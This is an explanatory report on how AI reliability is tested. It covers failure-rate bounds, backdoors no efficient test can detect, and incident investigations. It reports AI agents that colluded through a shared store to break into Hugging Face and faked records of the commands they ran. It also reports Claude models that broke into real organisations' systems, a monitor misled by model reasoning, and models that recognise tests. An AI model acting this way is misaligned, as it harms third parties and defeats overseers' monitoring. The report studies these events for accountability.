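Finally, the limit holds only if the person or program grading the answers recognises every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n.

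Even if all these assumptions held, the rule would bound only the failure rate in ordinary use, not the success rate of someone searching for a failure. If one prompt in a billion gets dangerous instructions out of a model, ordinary users will rarely type it, but an attacker who finds it once can keep using it.

The rule also doesn't help with a model that behaves differently when tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses, but recognises 99.9% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 10,000 tests it would misbehave 0.1 times on average, so there is about a 90% chance that the tester would see no failures. The tester would then put the failure rate at no more than 0.03%, when the true rate was 33 times as high. Running more tests would eventually expose this model, but not one that recognised every test.

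### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with software that helps fly aircraft. A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini thought this was not unreasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

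In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long a tester would wait to see a failure in a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program runs for about ten billion hours between failures, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

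Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One was to fix bugs as they were found and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% at the first stage of debugging to less than 0.1% at the sixth. But if the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

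The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version failed once in a million runs, and the failures were unrelated, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But the failures tend to be related. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. The same may happen when a developer uses one AI model to catch another's mistakes, especially if both models learned from similar data.

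Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what someone should believe after software has run for t hours without failing. If that person began with no opinion about its reliability, the chance that it will run for another s hours is:

t ÷ (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. Anyone confident of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test would need to have been nearly as confident before it began.

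That earlier confidence has to come from other evidence. A good track record helps, but less than people might expect. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we began with no opinion about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). A developer that had released ten models without a serious incident would therefore still have a 1 in 12 chance of one with the next release. Even this estimate assumes that the next model is the same sort of product as the last ten, but developers build new models to do things the old ones couldn't.

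Engineers can also keep a design simple, change it only a little at a time, or prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. But a proof may contain mistakes, and the specification may not match the real world. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining all these kinds of evidence would justify somewhat stronger claims, but not ones several orders of magnitude stronger. These methods help less with frontier models than with aircraft software, because frontier models are not simple and nobody can write a complete specification of how they should behave.

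One solution is to design the rest of the system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. This encouraged them to add separate safety mechanisms. An AI developer could similarly restrict what a model can do if it misbehaves, and an auditor could test the restrictions, which may be much simpler than the model.

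Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and concluded that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made it practical to simulate very long tests, but this shifted the doubt to whether the test set-up was sound and the results had been judged correctly. AI testers face much the same problem. A large developer could run 30 million prompts, but people couldn't read all the answers, so another model would have to grade them. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

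### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The rule of three treats every pass alike, but some passes are closer to failure than others. A prompt that gets a refusal in one test might get a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to predict how a model will behave when it receives many more prompts than the testers tried. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

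Testers first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by sampling many answers to the same prompt or, with less computation, by calculating the probability the model gives to a particular harmful answer. They then convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. If they plot each of these scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, the points should lie close to a straight line. They can extend this line to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

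For example, suppose the worst prompt in a test of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000 tries and the tenth worst once in 10,000. Then −ln p is 9.2 for the tenth worst and 6.9 for the worst, a quarter lower. Extending the straight line through these two points lowers −ln p by another quarter each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. The worst of 10,000 prompts should succeed about 0.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%.

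Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000. The average error across the main experiment was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ten.

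Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any useful answer. In a smaller experiment that searched whole answers for a keyword, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The method depends on an assumption about the rarest and worst prompts. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a large sample follow one of three mathematical patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel pattern, and also assume that the test set is big enough for it to appear. They fit their line to only ten prompts, so a few unusual ones can shift it a lot. They tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, whereas popular models receive billions.

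The method also assumes that future prompts will be like the test prompts, so it doesn't account for attackers who learn from each refusal. Even so, it gets more information from a clean test than counting passes does, and it can warn a developer about a failure that hasn't happened yet. It would not warn of a failure that produces no near misses, such as one that occurs only when the user enters a secret code.

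### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Auditing games show how often auditors find particular planted flaws. One such flaw is a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes a model misbehave when it receives a particular trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

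"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The model performs well on the bank's own test cases. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

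There are several ways to build such a backdoor, and they defeat auditors with different kinds of access.

| Backdoor | Models it works on | What the auditor can see | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Any | Inputs and outputs | Forging a signature |
| Random Fourier features | Models trained by that method | Everything, including weights and training data | Certain lattice problems |
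| Random networks | Simple networks with one hidden layer | Everything, including weights and training data | Finding a hidden pattern in random data |

In the black-box version, the company adds a signature checker to the model. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If part of the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some of the company's signed inputs wouldn't help the auditor make new ones. An auditor who could inspect the weights might find the checker.

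The white-box versions are more surprising because the auditor can inspect everything. They apply to training methods that begin by choosing random numbers, which determine the features of the data that the model will use. The dishonest company otherwise follows the method on the right data, but chooses numbers that look random and contain a hidden pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can use it to change the model's answers. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, an auditor would have to solve a problem that cryptographers think no efficient program can solve.

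For random Fourier features, that problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The version for simple neural networks relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which in turn relies on the difficulty of planted clique, the problem of finding a small, tightly connected group hidden in a large random network.

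### Whether the 2026 cryptography results change this

In November 2026, Anthropic published new quantum algorithms for attacking lattice problems. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithms exploit the special algebraic structure of some lattices and don't threaten the systems now in use. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) reports that Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without this structure, even with a quantum computer. Some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the theory behind these unstructured lattices.

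The Fourier-feature backdoor relies on lattices without special structure, so it still appears to hold and may even be better supported than before. The version for simple networks relies on planted clique, which isn't a lattice problem, so the lattice results don't directly affect it.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any widely used signature scheme is among them. If one is, an auditor might be able to expose a backdoor built on it. But the black-box construction works with any secure signature scheme, so a dishonest developer could instead use one from the US government's post-quantum standards, which the companies say the weaknesses don't affect.

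### How far the backdoor result reaches

Goldwasser and colleagues show that undetectable backdoors are possible, but not how common they are. Someone has to plant such a backdoor deliberately, so the result doesn't establish how easily auditors can find accidental flaws. Their white-box proofs also apply to models much simpler than today's language models.

Poisoning the training data is a common way to plant a backdoor in a language model, but it can't provide this kind of cryptographic protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied attackers who add training examples that pair a trigger with bad behaviour. The attack works only if the model learns the rule that identifies a trigger, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor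 that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

This is of limited help to an auditor, because the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an auditor who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have any. Kaneko's proof covers reconstructing a known backdoor, not detecting an unknown one. It also doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker hides in the random numbers or writes directly into the weights.

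Goldwasser and colleagues suggest some defences that don't require finding the backdoor. An auditor could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the developer used them. This would provide evidence that testing the finished model cannot, but producing the proof would take much more computing than the training. Adding random noise to each input can also disrupt a trigger, but only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. Training the model a little further is less reliable, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

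### One failure against any number of passes

One recorded failure proves that a model can fail in that way, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. To prove that it never fails, a tester would have to try every possible input. This is feasible for a device with ten on/off switches, which has 1,024 settings, but not for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^94 possible sequences of 20 words, and models accept inputs thousands of times longer. A report of "no failures" is therefore much more useful if the auditor also states how many tests were run and where the prompts came from. A reader can then work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be, which will be above zero however many tests there were.

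## What incidents and systems in use have shown

Once a system is in use, people can count its failures instead of estimating them, and compare the count with what earlier tests led them to expect. Some of the best evidence of this kind comes from a hospital warning system and from driverless cars. For frontier models, most of it comes from investigations of incidents.

### A sepsis warning that did badly outside

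Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. An external validation tests a system's claimed accuracy on data and sites that its developer did not choose.

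The study's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Tossing a coin would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

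Epic may not have made an error in its own tests. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, so a high score at that point adds little information.

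These results apply only to the older version of the model, which some hospitals have since replaced. They also varied widely between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first model gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune using data from its own past patients. Some of the 2021 researchers helped test it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The table gives results from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

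| Health system | AUC | Cut-off score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites, so this time the developer's claim held up well. The first version, which ran silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84.

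A high AUC can still come with many false alarms. At MetroHealth, about 180 of every 10,000 visits in the analysis involved sepsis. The model flagged 60% of those, or 108, along with about 430 visits that didn't involve sepsis. It also rescores each patient every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

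The right cut-off differed so much between sites that a hospital copying another's setting could miss many more cases than it expected. The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. All four health systems had tuned the model first, so a hospital that skips this step might get worse results. The study wasn't designed to test whether the alerts save lives.

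A product can stay in use after an unfavourable validation. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its crash record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77, which makes its rate 82% lower.

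Waymo's crash record is much easier to interpret than most evidence about language models. An injury crash is a definite event that federal rules require the company to report, and people driving in the same areas provide a comparison. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had more than 1,000. The record is long enough to rule out luck as the explanation, because chance would rarely move a count of about 180 by more than 30 in either direction.

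Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police reports and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because denser areas have more crashes. It also adds an allowance for injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which a national estimate puts at 32% of injury crashes. Without that allowance, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such allowance for crashes that set off an airbag, and its rate for those is also 82% lower.

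Earlier testing had suggested the same thing. Waymo had reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and run its software through them in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it took the place of the driver who had started it, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. But a simulation of known crashes can't show how often the cars would run into new kinds of problems on the road.

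Waymo did this analysis itself, which is an obvious weakness. However, it publishes the data so that others can repeat the work, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has done its own study. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes overall, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police.

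The IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and only 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes qualified. With so few, the results for individual cities were uneven. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Both studies also depend on mileage figures that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other driverless car companies don't provide theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

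The human comparison group includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That comparison is reasonable for judging whether Waymo makes the roads safer than they are now, but a sober and attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat.

Waymo also pools results from all its software releases, which could hide a bad one. If a faulty release drove 5 million of the 271 million miles and crashed as often as human drivers do, it would add about 15 injury crashes, and Waymo's overall rate would still be about 81% lower than the human one. Waymo relies on a separate review to decide whether each new release is safe enough, so the pooled record is mainly evidence that the review has worked in the past.

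Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, so it doesn't report them separately. By the rule of three, even 271 million miles without a fatal crash would show only that the rate was probably below one per 90 million miles.

The record also doesn't apply to every road. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted. If so, the incident wouldn't have affected its crash rate even if the comparison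 had included freeways, because a crash count leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash.

Frontier models have no comparable record. Nobody has agreed on which unit of use would correspond to a mile for a general-purpose model, or which people to compare the model with. Investigators have instead studied individual incidents, sometimes in great detail.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

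In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine part of the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI, spread over three visits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth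 about $400,000.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The creators of ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the required method, so many agents had a task they couldn't complete. Some looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used the store this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

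The agents seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. They had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the required method. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group, and they were generally inclined to help other agents.

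A test of one agent at a time could hardly have revealed this, because the attack depended on impossible tasks, a shared store and many agents running at once. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, so there had been some warning inside the company.

Less than two weeks before these agents started work, METR had correctly reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a high rate. It had also expected OpenAI to notice anything worse, which proved too optimistic. METR based that expectation on OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's use of Sol, but this attack took place during an evaluation, and about 95% of the agents involved ran on a different, unreleased model. The case still shows that good monitoring in one part of a company is weak evidence that the company will notice problems elsewhere.

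Wijk and colleagues also checked whether they had seen enough of the evidence. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limitations of this sample, OpenAI supplied a much larger set. They then picked 100 messages at random from the message board and checked whether their transcripts included the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Financial auditors use a similar check to test whether a stock list is complete.

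The records were not entirely reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command from the one it actually ran. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators couldn't rule out better ones that left no trace.

The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse most of it. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The analysing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

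OpenAI had agreed to seven questions about a period ending on 13 July, and it could redact any non-public information. It had also shut down the main model involved, so the investigators couldn't question it or rerun it under different conditions. They were not asked to determine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how the behaviour had arisen in training. Yet METR wants investigations of serious incidents to examine how an agent's motives arose from its training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

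Some readers thought these terms were unacceptable. In the comments on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that a truly independent inquiry would need the kind of access and editorial freedom that US transport accident investigators have. The inquiry lacked that kind of access and freedom, but it still produced a detailed account of the agents' reasoning that outsiders could not have got from a planned test.

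### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI first disclosed the break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations and that neither had noticed the activity.

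Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September. By then it had found a fourth case, in transcripts it had missed in its first search. All four happened during tests built by the same outside company. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but someone had set up the tests incorrectly, so it did have access.

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its surroundings |
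|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into another organisation's system, then stopped | Decided that it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised it was wrong |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
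| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

In July, Anthropic had described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. Anthropic changed its mind after running experiments on the transcripts. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points during the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

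Using the same method, researchers found that one good outcome may have been luck. The unreleased model had stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, but it usually continued the attack after being restarted from earlier points.

Anthropic's audits before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. But Anthropic had one weak warning. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and the one trained without certain exercises in respecting boundaries did slightly worse on behavioural tests. The difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found that version more useful, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out those exercises a mistake.

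The incidents also gave Anthropic a realistic test of its safeguards. One monitor, designed to review transcripts afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at risk. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Reading a model's reasoning usually helps a monitor, so testers might not have thought to check whether it could make detection worse.

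Anthropic could investigate much more than the team at OpenAI could, because it was able to rerun its models and examine their training, but it was investigating itself. In September it announced an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information. These terms are considerably broader than those OpenAI offered.

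### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

How often a model misbehaves is hard to estimate from incidents. The three cases in Anthropic's first search involved six runs out of about 141,000, or 1 in 23,500. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found no other cases as severe. All four cases together involved seven runs out of 481 million, or 1 in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower than the first, although the models were no better behaved. A useful rate would count only the runs in which a model had a real opportunity to do harm, and Anthropic hasn't published that number.

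Any count of incidents may also be too low, because a company that doesn't look for them will have fewer to report. Anthropic began searching only after another company had disclosed a problem, and its first search missed an incident.

Comparisons between models are difficult for similar reasons. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased model, but this doesn't show that it was more dangerous than Sol. Most of the agents OpenAI launched might have run on that model, and the investigators' report doesn't give the number launched on each.

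Researchers can compare models by turning an incident into a test. Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises with no permitted solution, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke harm, so these figures don't estimate how often the models would cause it in ordinary use. The newer models also took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was a simulation.

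Anthropic also recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its released models, including Opus 4.8, carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in a way that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding cheating in training can make such attacks more likely. The investigators at OpenAI had no opportunity to test this possible cause.

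## Disclosure of known errors and inaccuracies

In a disclosure, a developer reports what it already knows about its model, whereas a test produces new evidence. Disclosure usually costs less than testing and can cover faults that no outsider would think to test for. But the developer decides how hard to look for errors and, unless the law requires otherwise, which ones to disclose. Anthropic, for example, searched for its hacking incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

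### Drug labels, financial controls and system cards

The label of an American prescription drug has a section on adverse reactions, usually with a table showing the percentage of trial patients who had each side effect on the drug and on a placebo. If 12% of patients on the drug had headaches and 9% on the placebo did, the drug probably accounts for about 3 of those 12 percentage points. The label lists reactions discovered after approval separately, often without rates, because people report them voluntarily and nobody knows exactly how many took the drug.

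Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers of companies listed in the US must assess their company's financial controls every year and disclose any material weakness, meaning a fault in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts. They must disclose the weakness even if the accounts turn out to be right. At larger companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on the controls.

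AI developers have much more freedom over what goes into a system card. In April 2025, OpenAI's card for its o3 and o4-mini models gave results from PersonQA, a test of facts about people. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate (how often a model makes things up) of 33% for o3, about twice that of the older o1. o3 also gave more correct answers, and OpenAI attributed both results to o3 making more claims. OpenAI has since replaced these models. The company deserves some credit for publishing a figure that made a new product look worse, but the figure is little help to someone who uses the model with web search or asks it about anything other than people.

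Some disclosures include no numbers. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists several limitations, including the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes. The warning is useful, but readers can't tell from it how much to discount the test results.

### A hospital product with almost no errors

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement over allegations that the product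 was less accurate than Pieces claimed.

By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination to be 95% confident of its claim. If a clinician took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, checking them all would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one person working full time. Finding one severe hallucination would raise the requirement to about 474,000 summaries.

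Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, which was enough to do this. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, about 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination. A hospital might reasonably accept that rate, but it would want to know how Pieces arrived at it.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. An outsider can't decide who was right without knowing how many summaries the company checked and what it counted as severe. Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it. It must also tell customers about known or foreseeable harmful uses of its products and tell hospital staff how far to rely on them. The agreement lasts five years, and Pieces says it involved no financial penalty, as reported in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG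 Paxton's press release over agreement*.

### An AI detector tested on the wrong text

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other systems. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that this claim was false or unsupported.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway built the model Workado used for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, but Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students also published their test results.

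| Type of text | What the students measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | Share of all texts classified correctly | 98.3% |
| Non-academic | Share of all texts classified correctly (best result) | 74.5% |
| Non-academic | Share of AI-written texts recognised as AI-written | 53.2% |

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it said that independent testing had put the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content at 53%. That is a little misleading, because the figure covers only AI-written texts and the testers, though independent of Workado, had built the model.

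An FTC official added that the product "did no better than a coin toss", which is true only for AI-written texts. If the two non-academic results come from the same test and half the texts in it were AI-written, the tool correctly classified about 96% of the human texts (2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8), compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. This difference would matter a lot to a student who feared a false accusation. An editor trying to keep out AI-written articles would still find the tool almost useless, because it would miss nearly half of them.

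The correct figures were already public, so nobody needed to test the tool again to find the problem. The FTC alleges that Workado relied solely on the academic result. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The company must keep its test data and its reasons for thinking the data suits the product's expected use. It must also email its subscribers about the settlement, but it doesn't have to show customers the evidence. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish the tool's efficacy on its website. The FTC declined, saying the order already offered substantial protection.

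The FTC apparently considered going further. In May, its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order does not include this duty, although one clause still refers to it by name.

### Eleven months without a filter

The most serious recent disclosure by a frontier developer came in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic runs classifiers that block its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but from May 2025 to April 2026 these were not running on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access in that time and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

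A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so staff had no record of the requests that the classifiers should have caught. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated groups it worries about.

Anthropic later used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately attacked the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

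Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did not increase the risk of an attack, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is plausible, but the conclusion depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic was less reassuring about its safeguards in general, and said the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Anthropic also corrected its previous risk report, which it published in February while the filters were still off. It had listed real-time classifiers among its safeguards but had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It now says the risk of its models helping someone make a known chemical or biological weapon was "low" at that time, instead of "very low".

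### Could an outside test have found the gap?

An ordinary pre-release test would almost certainly have missed that 50,000 people were using the model without filters. Testers using the public product would have found the filters working, and testing an unfiltered version would only have shown what the model could do without them. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but its reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated research, not biological weapons.

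Anyone with a contractor's account could have found the gap in minutes by making a request that the filters were supposed to block, but the hard part was knowing to try it there. An auditor could have checked for completeness, as financial auditors do with a stock list, by asking for a list of every route by which people reach the model, comparing it with billing or computing records to find any missing routes, and looking for filter logs from each one. A platform with millions of exchanges and no flags would have stood out.

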